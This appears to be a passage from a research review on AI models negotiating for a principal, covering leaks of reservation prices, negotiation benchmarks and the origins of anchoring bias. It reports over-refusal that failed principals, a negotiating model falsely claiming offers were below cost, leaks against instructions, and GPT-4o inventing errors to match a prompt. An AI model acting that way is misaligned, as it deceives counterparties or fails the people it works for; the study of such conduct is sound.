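Suppose the seller's negotiator asks $520 and the buyer writes, "Is that your best price?" Any of the following replies would help him.

| Kind of leak | The negotiator's reply | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the limit | "I can't go below $400." | Her exact minimum |
| Hinting at it | "There's plenty of room below $520." | Her minimum is well under $520 |
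| Revealing a weakness | "She moves abroad on Friday and wants it gone." | Waiting would cost her |
| A pattern of offers | "$460," and after his next refusal, "$430." | Her minimum may be about $400 |

Li and Shi test the kinds of leak that involve words in PrincipalBench, a set of 75 conversations in which a model represents one person, the principal, while talking to another. In the used-car item, the seller asks $15,000, would accept $12,000, and tells her negotiator not to reveal this minimum or her eagerness to sell. In the paper's sample exchange, the buyer asks for her lowest price, and the negotiator tells him $12,000 and later adds that she seems "pretty motivated". Li and Shi call this second error "posture", meaning a signal that the principal is eager, rushed or flexible. They also count leaks in documents, such as a sales listing that mentions the $12,000.

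A pattern of offers can reveal a limit without any words. The offers of $520, $460 and $430 each close half the remaining distance to $400. A buyer who suspects a rule of this kind doesn't need to know the fraction. If each offer closes the same fraction of the distance to a limit *L*, three successive offers satisfy (*p*₂ − *L*)² = (*p*₁ − *L*)(*p*₃ − *L*), which gives

*L* = (*p*₁*p*₃ − *p*₂²) / (*p*₁ + *p*₃ − 2*p*₂)

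For the camera, this is 12,000/30, or $400. Making each concession smaller than the last is standard advice for negotiators. The formula gives the price the concessions are converging on, so it reveals the negotiator's minimum only if the negotiator bases its concessions on that minimum.

Most offers don't clearly reveal a reservation value. In TERMS-Bench, the tested model has to infer the scripted counterparty's reservation value, urgency and stance from its prices and messages. Zhang and colleagues average the model's errors on all three into a belief-error score. Some versions of the counterparty concede mostly according to these hidden traits, while others respond more to the model's recent moves. If a seller drops her price by $30 because the buyer just raised his bid by $30, the drop is poor evidence of her minimum. Another version adds random noise to the prices.

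### The price of one sentence

Suppose the used car's seller would accept no less than $12,000 and the buyer would pay up to $14,000. The surplus is $2,000, and an even split gives a price of $13,000. A buyer who learns the seller's minimum and refuses to pay more takes the whole surplus. The leak costs the seller $1,000, which is less than 8% of the $13,000 price but all of her gain from the sale.

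In general, a fully exploited leak costs the principal whatever share of the surplus it would otherwise have received, so a principal with a good bargainer loses the most. Claude Opus 4.6's 69% share of the surplus in TERMS-Bench would be worth $1,380 on the car, and GPT-4o-mini's 19% share would be worth $380.

Leaking a hint costs the seller less than leaking the exact figure, but it can still be expensive. Suppose the camera's buyer can make only one offer and thinks the seller's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from $300 to $600. His best offer is $450, which balances the price against the chance of refusal and gives the seller $50 more than her minimum. If he learns from a hint that her minimum is no higher than $420, he should offer $420, because she is now certain to accept. Her gain falls to $20, and it would fall to zero if he learned the exact figure.

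Liu measured the cost of a leak with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the benchmark used for the false-deadline test. Its scripted counterparty responds to what the negotiator reveals according to fixed rules. If the negotiator states its limit, the counterparty offers exactly that amount and doesn't move. If the negotiator reveals a weakness, such as a deadline or the lack of an alternative, the counterparty concedes at most half of the surplus above the principal's limit. Liu could therefore compare the results of the same negotiation with and without a sentence stating the limit.

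Each deal scores 0 at the principal's limit and 1 at the best terms a negotiator could get without breaking its duties. A careful rule-based program averaged 0.70. After Liu added the disclosing sentence and changed nothing else, the program averaged 0.00. Its deal rate also fell, from 82% to 60%. One likely reason is that the principal tightened its limit partway through in 30% of situations, so a counterparty that held to the old figure was offering too little.

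Liu repeated the test with two small language models. Liu added the extra sentence to the end of each model's first message, but only in the copy the counterparty received.

| Model | Average score without the sentence | Average score with it | Change in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.19 | −0.01 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.32 |

The first two columns understate the loss from a leak, because the models had often leaked their limits in the original run too. The last column includes only pairs in which both runs ended in a deal and the model did not leak its limit in the original run. This left 609 of 1,292 pairs for Gemma and 344 of 1,292 for Qwen. Both models lost less than the rule-based program did, as expected, since they are weaker bargainers and had less surplus to lose.

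These figures are worst-case losses from stating a limit. Liu deliberately made the counterparty harsher than today's language-model negotiators, which often fail to use a disclosed limit.

### How often models leak

The 17 open-weight models in Liu's main test stated their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. The detector counted a leak when the limit appeared in the same sentence as wording such as "the lowest we can accept", and it ignored sentences that only repeated the counterparty's offer. It missed paraphrases and leaks through the pattern of offers, so the true rates are probably higher.

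Sixteen of the 17 models were better at obeying their limit than at keeping it secret. Granite-4.2-30B, for example, agreed to terms beyond its limit in 1% of negotiations but stated the limit in 48%. The exception, Qwen3.5-0.8B, rarely stated its limit but broke it in 26% of negotiations.

The negotiator often stated its limit without being asked. In some versions of each situation, the counterparty tried to extract information, and the negotiator stated its limit only one percentage point more often than with a cooperative counterparty. This comparison probably understates the effect of a direct question, because some of these attempts asked for unrelated facts, such as part of a Social Security number.

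In one billing dispute, Gemma-4-26B-A4B played a customer whose limit was $145, and the internet provider offered a $140 credit. The model asked for $165 but threatened a formal complaint unless they agreed on at least $145, and the deal closed at exactly $145. Revealing a limit in a threat is an easy mistake to make, since a number makes a threat to walk away more specific. Gemma was one of the two models that stated their limits least often, in 2% of negotiations.

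Li and Shi found that some models avoid leaks by refusing too much. Nine of the 13 models they tested mostly refused improper questions while still carrying out the principal's legitimate requests. Three refused so broadly that they failed their own principals, and GLM-4.6 fell in between. The researchers wrote new items to check that this split did not depend on the original ones.

| Group | Items | Leaked something | Leaked a private limit | Refused a legitimate request |
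|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | Original | 12% | 2% | 14% |
| Selective | New | 18% | 9% | 9% |
| Over-refusing | Original | 3% | 0% | 67% |
| Over-refusing | New | 1% | 0% | 82% |

A low leak rate is therefore weak evidence that a model negotiates well. A model that refuses to discuss the car won't reveal the $12,000, but it won't sell the car either. The rates also combine three versions of the prompt, two of which included instructions to be loyal to the principal, so they don't show how often a model leaks without such instructions. Many of the items concern other tasks, such as mediating between employees or screening emails.

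*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an instruction to keep information private helps. Each of its 200 tasks gave three to seven agents up to ten rounds to agree on a joint proposal, such as a plan to add renewable energy to a power grid. Each agent held private information relevant to the task. In some runs, the prompt listed the items to keep private and the penalties for revealing them. In others, the model had to work out for itself what was sensitive.

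The table shows the percentage of private items that leaked. A full leak is a verbatim disclosure, and the totals also include hints and partial disclosures.

| Model | All leaks, no instruction | All leaks, with instruction | Full leaks, no instruction | Full leaks, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.5% | 10.1% |
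| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 11.0% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 12.6% | 8.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate with the instruction, but the detailed results give 25.0%.)

The instruction helped every model, but even GPT-5 leaked a quarter of the items. Most of the leaks were partial. In the paper's example, a GPT-5 agent told another agent that a large new project made its side's need urgent, which is the same kind of weakness as the camera seller's move on Friday.

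These rates probably don't carry over directly to price negotiations. The agents shared a goal, and the researchers designed the tasks so that private information was hard to leave out. GPT-5 also judged the transcripts, including its own. It answered a specific question about each item, such as whether a chairman had a financial interest in a project. Having that question may have helped it notice hints that a negotiator would miss.

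### Whether the other side uses what it learns

A leaked reservation value costs nothing if the counterparty ignores it. *Used Car Salesbots?* tested whether models use this information by telling one side the other's exact reservation value. The less informed side knew only the range that its counterparty's value came from. Copies of the same model bargained over cheap groceries and household goods, such as rice and soap, with 80 negotiations per condition.

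In theory, the informed side should get most of the surplus. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, it got less than half with all five models.

| Model | Seller's share when only the seller is informed | Buyer's share when only the buyer is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.7% | 34.5% |

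Each of these shares is also lower than what the same role received when neither side knew the other's limit, so knowing the limit seems to have hurt the informed side. The researchers attribute this to the informed side conceding toward an ambitious offer from the uninformed side. Knowing both limits may also make the midpoint look like the obvious fair price. A camera buyer who opens at $500 for this reason has little room left when the seller, who doesn't know the buyer's limit, asks for $580.

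Cosentino and colleagues found something similar when they gave car negotiators a ranked list of the other side's priorities but not the other side's reservation value. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal, giving the list to only the seller raised the buyer's average result by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance. Giving the list to only the buyer changed little.

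The researchers attributed the pattern to sellers moving their offers toward what they thought the buyer wanted and getting little in return. A better list of the buyer's wishes therefore gave sellers more ways to concede. Buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted.

Other experiments show that models can exploit a known value under different rules. In the bargaining game of *Who Should Know What?*, a limit of two messages allows one side to make a single offer, which the other must accept or reject. Knowing the buyer's value increased the seller's gain with all ten models when the seller made the offer, but left the seller no better off with nine of the ten when the buyer made it. This is expected, because a seller that can only accept or reject has almost no way to use the information.

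In the baseline for this comparison, both sides knew only whether a profitable price existed. A buyer facing an informed seller knew less than that, so part of the seller's gain may come from the buyer's ignorance.

When both sides knew each other's values, a GPT-5.1 seller that made the only offer took 97.3% of the surplus, up from 68.8% in the baseline. Allowing six messages cut its share to 74.5%, but Grok 4.7 sellers that spoke first still took 98.7% with six messages. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, both sides made their offers at the same time, so neither could present the other with a final price. That difference may explain much of the conflict between the two studies, although they also tested mostly different models.

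A principal can't rely on a counterparty to ignore a leaked limit, because exploiting one doesn't take a sophisticated model. A buyer can follow the same rule as Liu's scripted counterparty, which offers the limit and refuses to move. If only one in four buyers exploited the car seller's $12,000 minimum and the rest still split the surplus evenly, the expected cost of the leak would be $250 instead of $1,000.

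### When disclosure helps the principal

Sometimes a principal is better off if the other side knows its reservation value. Suppose another camera buyer can pay no more than $450, and the seller, who thinks he could pay $600, holds out for $500. They don't make a deal, although any price from $400 to $450 would suit both. If he tells her his limit and she believes him, they might settle at $425. Disclosing the limit isn't a leak as long as he wanted her to know it.

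*Who Should Know What?* paired four models with one another and scored each negotiation by whether it ended in a deal and how evenly the deal divided the surplus. When the surplus was small, giving both sides exact values, instead of only telling them whether a profitable price existed, raised the scores of all six pairings by 8 to 78 points out of 100. When the surplus was large, it lowered the scores of the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 by 13 to 28 points. Exact information helps most when there is little to divide, because the few prices that suit both sides are easy to miss.

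A low-value buyer still has to convince the seller that its value is low, because a high-value buyer has good reason to make the same claim. In the supply contract that Liang and Xu studied, each unit costs $30 to make and resells for $60, and the size of the order can make the claim credible. Suppose, for simplicity, that demand is exactly 80 or 40 units (in the experiment, these were averages) and that the two sides split the profit evenly.

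| Buyer's real demand | Contract | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 80 units | 80 units for $3,600 | $1,200 |
| 80 units | 40 units for $1,800 | $600 |
| 40 units | 40 units for $1,800 | $600 |
| 40 units | 80 units for $3,600 | −$1,200 |

A low-demand buyer would lose $1,200 if it accepted the contract meant for a high-demand buyer, so it benefits if the seller knows its demand is low. A high-demand buyer could pretend to have low demand, but it would get only a small order and earn half as much. A request for 40 units is therefore more convincing than a statement that demand is low. In the experiment, the models' opening requests distinguished the two kinds of buyer.

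The high-demand buyer's large order reveals that there is more profit to share, so the seller may demand a higher payment per unit. The buyer has to accept some of this risk, because hiding its demand would mean ordering too little.

Disclosing preferences can also create value when a deal covers several goods or terms. Cosentino and colleagues found that the two sides' combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148 when each received the other's priorities. In the trading game of *Who Should Know What?*, exact values were more useful than rankings when there were ten kinds of goods, raising GPT-5.1's gains from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. But with two kinds of goods, exact values reduced GPT-6 Sol's gains from 97.7% to 90.8%. Rankings were enough to find good trades in this simpler game, and exact values led to more counteroffers that took from the other side and shrank the total.

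### False limits and costs

A stated limit may also be a bluff rather than a leak. The camera's seller, who would take $400, might say "I can't go below $450." A buyer who believes this may pay more. A buyer who has learned to distrust such statements may also ignore a true limit, which makes honest disclosure less useful and accidental leaks less costly.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, GPT-5.2 rated how honest the informed negotiators were about their own limits, on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true claims, 2 means withholding information without lying, and 4 means full helpfulness. Average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26. The uninformed side scored between 2.25 and 2.69 on a similar scale of credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. In a negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus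 4.7 seller lied about its minimum, overstating it by about $1 on a product that costs a few dollars.

The informed sellers misled the buyer but still got less than half the surplus. The researchers suggest that the misstatements were not credible enough to move the price.

A negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* shows how a seller's false claim about its cost might affect a buyer's beliefs. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of $22.40, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, could pay up to $26.60. The buyer offered $23.30 and then $25. The seller replied each time that the offer was below its cost, although it had calculated in its private reasoning that $25 would earn it a profit of $2.60. The buyer then estimated in its own private reasoning that the cost was "somewhat above 25", and raised its offer to $26.

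The seller also called this offer below cost and rejected it, although it would have earned $3.60. Neither side gained anything. The buyer might have gone up to $26 without the false claim, so a single exchange cannot show that the claim changed its offer. An experimenter could test this by having a scripted seller make the same offers with a true cost claim, a false one or none.

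## Whether the biases come from training text

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict words in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. In post-training, developers tune the resulting base model with example answers or rewards so that it follows instructions and holds conversations. A bias could come from either stage, from the model's design, or from a reasonable habit that doesn't suit the situation.

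### Four explanations

Suppose a seller randomly sets a camera's asking price at $600, and the language model negotiating for the buyer offers $500 instead of the $450 it had planned. The model may be imitating people, because its pretraining text contains many examples of buyers who conceded too much after a high opening price.

Post-training may also have made the model too agreeable. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocon (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, report that reasoning models often agree with a user's incorrect suggestions. (The "anchors" in the title are sentences that commit a model to agreeing, not numbers.) If a bargaining program passes the seller's messages to the model as user messages, the model could also agree too readily with the seller.

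Word order is another possible cause, since the model processes the opening offer before the rest of the talks. The negotiator may also be making a reasonable inference, because asking prices usually give some information about value.

| Explanation | Bias before post-training? | What should change the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | Yes | Removing biased human judgments from the text |
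| Agreeableness | Little or none | Rewarding justified disagreement |
| Word order | Yes | Moving the number to another position |
| Reasonable inference | Yes, if the model can use the context | Telling the model that the number is random |

More than one explanation could be true. The last prediction is the easiest to check, and Jhang does so for factual questions by comparing random and reliable sources. Takenami and colleagues provide a little evidence on agreeableness in bargaining. In their experiment, buyers with more agreeable personalities did not lose significantly more to an anchoring seller, but describing a personality in a prompt is a poor substitute for changing the post-training.

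### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning by tuning two base models on each other's usual tuning data. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because both models' training data is public. OLMo is usually tuned on Tulu-2, which consists of conversations, and T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format.

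The researchers tuned each base model on each of the two datasets three times, using a different random seed each time. The seed changes the order of the examples and some starting values. This produced 12 tuned models.

They then scored every model on 32 biases by comparing its answers to a neutral prompt and a biasing one. In the anchoring test, the neutral prompt asks a manager what share of a resource to allocate to some purpose. The biasing prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the answers moved in the direction expected of people.

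Each model had a list of 32 scores. If the tuning data determined the biases, models tuned on Tulu-2 should have similar lists whichever base model they came from. If pretraining determined the biases, the OLMo models should have similar lists whichever data they were tuned on.

The lists clustered by base model. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when models are closer to their own group than to the other group. The score was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Only grouping by base model was significantly better than chance, and even that grouping was weak, since models from different base models were on average only about 12% further apart than models from the same one.

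The pattern also varies by bias, as these averages over three seeds show.

| Base model | Tuning data | Anchoring | Framing effect | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.08 | 0.47 | −0.09 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.15 | 0.11 | −0.02 |

Anchoring and framing depended mostly on the base model, but loss aversion depended on the tuning data. A negotiator's loss aversion could therefore have a different origin from its anchoring on an opening price.

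Individual models varied a lot around these averages. The three T5 models tuned on Tulu-2 had anchoring scores of 0.28, 0.29 and −0.01. The framing result also looks fragile, because OLMo's large lead disappears in the original, fully tuned models, which scored 0.35 for OLMo and 0.44 for T5. To save money, the researchers had trained only a small set of added weights in their own versions and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples.

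Itzhak and colleagues found the same grouping by base model in six publicly available models built from Llama 2 and Mistral. Other teams had fully tuned these models, so the lower-compute tuning method is a less likely explanation for the pattern.

### How tuning can strengthen a bias

The same group had earlier reported a result that seems to conflict with this one. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found that tuned models mostly showed stronger biases than their base models. They tested three:

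- In the decoy effect, adding a clearly inferior option changes the choice between the other two. A buyer might switch to a $350 phone after seeing a worse phone at a higher price.
- In the certainty effect, people choose a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, which is worth $3,200 on average. They often reverse their preference when the chances are 25% and 20%.
- In belief bias, people judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows logically.

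The scores use the same scale as before, with 0 for no bias.

| Bias | Mistral base | Mistral tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy favoring the expensive option | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Decoy favoring the cheap option | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| Certainty effect | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.01 | 0.26 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

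The tuned T5's score fell to −0.18 because the model already chose the expensive product nearly every time without a decoy, leaving the score little room to rise.

Both findings can be true because the 2023 experiment compared models before and after tuning, while the 2025 experiment compared tuned models with one another. Suppose tuning on either dataset raises one base model's bias score from 0 to 0.4 and another's from 0 to 0.1. Tuning strengthens the bias in both, but the choice of base model explains the whole difference between the tuned models. The 2025 paper suggests that pretraining creates a latent tendency, which tuning then brings out.

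Some of the increase may come from how the researchers measured it. Base models often continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, so in the 2023 experiment the researchers scored base models by the probability they gave to each possible answer, but scored tuned models by what they wrote. The base version of GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time in the decoy test, so its low score is weak evidence of how prices affect its choices. When the prompt began with a few unrelated examples of the answer format, base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples, so the measurement method does not explain the whole increase.

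Tuning can also weaken or reverse a bias. OLMo's certainty score went from 0.00 to −0.13 in its original tuned version.

The 2023 results offer some evidence that human feedback contributes to the biases. GPT-3.5's certainty score was 0.24 in a version tuned on instructions and 0.67 in a later version that also learned from human ratings. OpenAI has not published exactly how the two versions differ. Even if human feedback contributes, agreeableness is not an obvious cause, because a choice between a sure $3,000 and a gamble contains no opinion for the model to agree with.

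### Pretraining is not the same as human bias

The cross-tuning experiment suggests that many biases depend on pretraining, but this does not prove that the models learned them from biased people. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and training method as well as in text. Any of these could have produced their different patterns of bias.

Training text could cause anchoring without containing human errors. Sellers generally ask for something close to what an item is worth, so a listing at $600 usually comes before a sale near $600. A model that learns this pattern will predict most of its training text well, and will go wrong only when it applies the pattern to an arbitrary number.

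To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to pretrain the same architecture on different texts. They could try removing biased judgments from ordinary text, but those would be hard to identify. If a camera sold for $550 after the seller opened at $600, the buyer may have been anchored, or the camera may have been worth $550. Negotiations written for the experiment would be easier to control, since the researchers would know why every price changed.

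| Version of the text | Opening prices | Buyers' offers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected buyers | Random | Ignore the opening |
| Biased buyers | Random | Move toward the opening |
| Rational buyers | Reflect the seller's minimum | Move only as far as the information justifies |

The rest of the text would have to be identical in all three versions, with as few other prices as possible. The researchers would give all the models the same tuning, then test them with numbers described as random. If anchoring appeared only in the model trained on biased buyers, that would support the imitation explanation. If it also appeared in the model trained on rational buyers, but not the third, accurate text would be enough to cause it. If it appeared in all three, the cause would probably be the architecture or something else the models share.

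Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different texts but called it "costly and unrealistic". The experiment would also need many repetitions, because the anchoring scores of otherwise identical models in their results had a standard deviation of about 0.10. A study would need about 16 tuned models for each pretrained version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10, and it should repeat the pretraining too.

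Continuing to train an existing model on each kind of negotiation would take less compute. This test could show that biased text can cause anchoring, but not that it caused the anchoring in today's models.

### Tracing an anchor through a model

Researchers can also look for anchoring inside a model. A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every word. Activation patching tests which activations matter by comparing three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the question normally. In the corrupted run, researchers alter the input enough to disrupt the answer. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but copy in one activation from the clean run. If this brings back the original answer, that activation carried relevant information.

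*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* applies the method to one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ten questions on which the model had already shown anchoring. On the questions that first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some number, the activations for that number mattered only in the first half of the layers, and they mattered no more than those for the words naming the question's subject.

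The researchers conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect. But information about one word can pass to later words as processing continues, so the anchor number may influence the later layers indirectly. The paper also says cognitive biases are inherited from training text, but the experiment does not test this.

Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the difference in each activation between two prompts by the rate at which the model's answer score would change in response to a small change in that activation. If an activation rises by 0.5 and the answer score falls by 0.4 per unit of increase, the estimated effect is −0.2.

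*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* uses this method on 100 multiple-choice questions with nine options each. An unrelated sentence about a slot machine mentions one of the wrong options, and the comparison prompt replaces that number with Xs. The table gives the average shift in the model's expected answer, as a percentage of the options' range.

| Model | After a low number | After a high number |
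|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −11.2% | +13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | −14.1% | +20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −3.5% | +4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | −6.3% | +2.3% |

Both base models already showed anchoring, so agreeableness from post-training cannot be the whole explanation. Reasonable inference does not explain the shifts well either, because a slot machine's output is unrelated to the right answer. Tuning strengthened three of the four shifts and weakened the other.

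Tuning also changed some of the connections that carried the anchor's effect through the model. About two-thirds of the most important 5% of connections between components were the same in the base and tuned versions. But for low numbers, base Qwen's own most important connections reproduced 92% of the anchor's effect on the answer score, while tuned Qwen's reproduced only 29% of it. The important connections were in the early layers of Llama but in the middle and later layers of Qwen, so the shallow pattern does not hold for every model.

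These methods show which pathway an anchor acts through, but not why the model developed it. The model could have developed the same pathway by learning from biased people or from informative prices.

### Confidence

Post-training may also affect anchoring by changing how sure a model is of its answers. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, compared base, instruction-tuned and distilled versions of Llama and Qwen (a distilled model learns from another model's outputs). They found that post-training changed how strongly a model's confidence was linked to its resistance to anchors.

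Post-training could therefore reduce anchoring if it makes models more confident. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces overconfidence in language models to post-training, specifically to human raters who dislike expressions of uncertainty. However, that paper studies how certain models sound, whereas Owusu and Feldman consider how strongly a model favors its answer. Training a negotiator to sound sure of its price may not make it harder to anchor.

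### Whether reading in order makes anchoring unavoidable

*Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) argues that anchoring is unavoidable in any model that reads from left to right. When such a model processes a word, it can use earlier words but not later ones, a restriction called causal masking. It combines the earlier words through attention, which gives each of them a weight.

The argument assumes causal masking, attention weights that are never negative and not all zero, and an output that depends on both the words and their positions. If a number comes before a question, the model's internal representation of the question is

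*h* = *h*₀ + Σ *A*ᵢ*V*ᵢ

where *h*₀ is the representation without attention to the number, *A*ᵢ is the weight on the number in layer *i*, and *V*ᵢ is the information that the number contributes there. At least one weight is above zero, so some trace of the number remains. Wu and colleagues conclude that the answer must contain at least Σ *A*ᵢ*H*(*V*ᵢ) of information about the number, where *H* measures how much information each contribution carries.

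The conclusion is too strong. The formula comes from a first-order approximation, and later layers could cancel or discard the trace. The formula can also give an impossible result. Suppose the number is equally likely to be high or low and nothing else in the prompt changes. Learning which number appeared then provides 0.69 nats of information. With 32 layers and an average weight of 0.05, which the researchers consider typical, the formula gives a minimum of 32 × 0.05 × 0.69, or 1.1 nats, but an answer cannot contain more than 0.69 nats of information about the number.

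A trace of the number is also not necessarily a bias, because it could move the answer away from the number or not affect the answer at all. In Bose's experiment, anchors had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's estimates of known facts.

Removing causal masking may not prevent anchoring either. T5 reads its prompt in both directions, but five of the six T5 models in the cross-tuning experiment had positive anchoring scores.

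The researchers' own tests support a weaker claim, that position matters. They gave 12 models 200 questions each, with an irrelevant number in one of eight sentences, and the number had a larger effect when it came earlier. The models belong to the generation of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 or earlier, so the tests provide little evidence about the reasoning models that followed.

In haggling, later numbers can matter more than the first. In the games that Bianchi and colleagues ran, GPT-4's offers closely followed the average of the previous two.

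Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the effects of order exactly would require averaging the model's answers over every possible order. Eight sentences have 40,320 possible orders, but averaging over a random sample of them would give a good approximation. Averaging over orders would make little sense for a negotiation, where the order of the offers shows who conceded and by how much.

*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) found large differences between models that all generate text one word at a time. Their responses should have been roughly similar if word order were the main cause. Six models looked for mistakes in 123 passages after a prompt stated a number of mistakes that was two too high in one version and two too low in another. The four GPT and Claude models changed the number of mistakes they reported by 82% to 94% of the difference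 between the two stated numbers, but the two Gemini models changed it by only 4% to 5%.

In one passage with four mistakes, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt claimed there were six, it reported the same mistake and invented five others. Yang notes that the experiment cannot distinguish anchoring from imitation or following instructions, though this result looks like agreeableness. The Gemini models also reported too few mistakes under every prompt, so their small response may not mean they resist anchors in general.

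### What remains untested in bargaining

In these experiments on the origin of biases, the models answered separate questions and did not bargain, so they had no counterparty and no deal to lose. Most of the experiments concern anchoring, and only the 2025 cross-tuning study also covers framing and loss aversion. None examines false deadlines, leaks or a preference for the first proposal.

The cross-tuned models could negotiate against a scripted seller with random opening prices, which would show whether the base model still matters when a number is part of an offer. Comparing negotiators before and after post-training would be harder, because a base model may write the seller's replies as well as its own. Showing it sample negotiations could teach it the format, but the prices in those samples could become anchors.

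## Prompts, reasoning and fixed rules as remedies

Most principals cannot retrain the model that bargains for them, but they can change its instructions or the program around it. Suppose the camera's seller opens at $600. The buyer's model reads the number, estimates what the camera is worth, chooses a counteroffer and later decides whether to accept. Each remedy acts on a different part of this process.

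| Remedy | What it should change |
|---|---|
| Warning | How much weight the model gives the $600 |
| Longer reasoning | Whether the model checks its first judgement |
| Several estimates | How much depends on one bad judgement |
| Fixed concession rule | Who chooses the counteroffer |
| Random opening | Where the negotiator's own offers start |
| Hard price limit | Which deals the negotiator can accept |

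### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) tested prompts of both kinds on forecasting questions. One question asks for the temperature at a beer festival in Ottawa and gives the previous Sunday's temperature as 68°F. One version adds that a forecaster called Tom predicts 60°F, and the other that Sally predicts 76°F.

The researchers asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o 12 such questions, with 30 runs per version. They then added instructions to reason step by step, state general principles first, ignore the expert's prediction, or review and correct the answer. Averaging their results for each question shows how far the answers moved, as a share of the gap between the two predictions.

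| Added instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 88% |
| Reason step by step | 89% | 89% |
| State principles first | 85% | 92% |
| Ignore the prediction | 88% | 89% |
| Review and correct | 80% | 87% |

None of the instructions helped noticeably. An expert's prediction is useful information, so a model that reasons carefully might still follow it. The instruction to ignore the prediction is a clearer test, because it leaves the model no reason to use the number.

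Showing GPT-4 both predictions worked better. On eight questions, one prediction was above its original answer and the other below, and its new answer was very close to the original. On the other four, both predictions were on the same side of the original answer, and the new answer was still far from it. The camera buyer's principal could similarly put a recent sale price of $430 next to the seller's $600. Finding such a price takes work, and adding it helps only if a fair price lies between the two.

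*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) also measured the drawbacks of prompts. GPT-4.1 graded a summary from 0 to 5. In some runs, the prompt called the text a revision and gave the attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had set at 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9.

| Added instruction | Drop in score when these details appear | Rise in score per extra point in the earlier score | Extra tokens per call |
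|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.27 | |
| Reason step by step | 0.63 | 0.51 | 17.7% |
| Disregard the earlier score | 0.46 | −0.01 | 6.2% |

Kapetanovic and colleagues use the total drop as their main measure and conclude that neither the warning nor the instruction to reason step by step worked. But the rise per extra point works like an anchoring index, and by that measure the warning removed the number's effect, while step-by-step reasoning nearly doubled it. The remaining drop may come from calling the text a revision. These results all concern a single summary.

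The warning also helped when GPT-4.1 classified 219 messages from a company's compliance system. A wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74% with or without the wrong label. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 68% to 63%.

Takenami and colleagues found that, in haggling, a warning fully protected only QwQ, a reasoning model. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step may not have the same effect.

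### Plausible and irrelevant numbers

The kind of number also matters. AnchorBench (Borjigin et al., 2026), a test cited by Jhang, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* makes a similar distinction for 11 models. The researchers tested related numbers with questions such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. They tested irrelevant numbers by, for example, mentioning that a slot machine had stopped on 114 and then asking what a pelican weighs. The table shows how often six of the models were clearly anchored.

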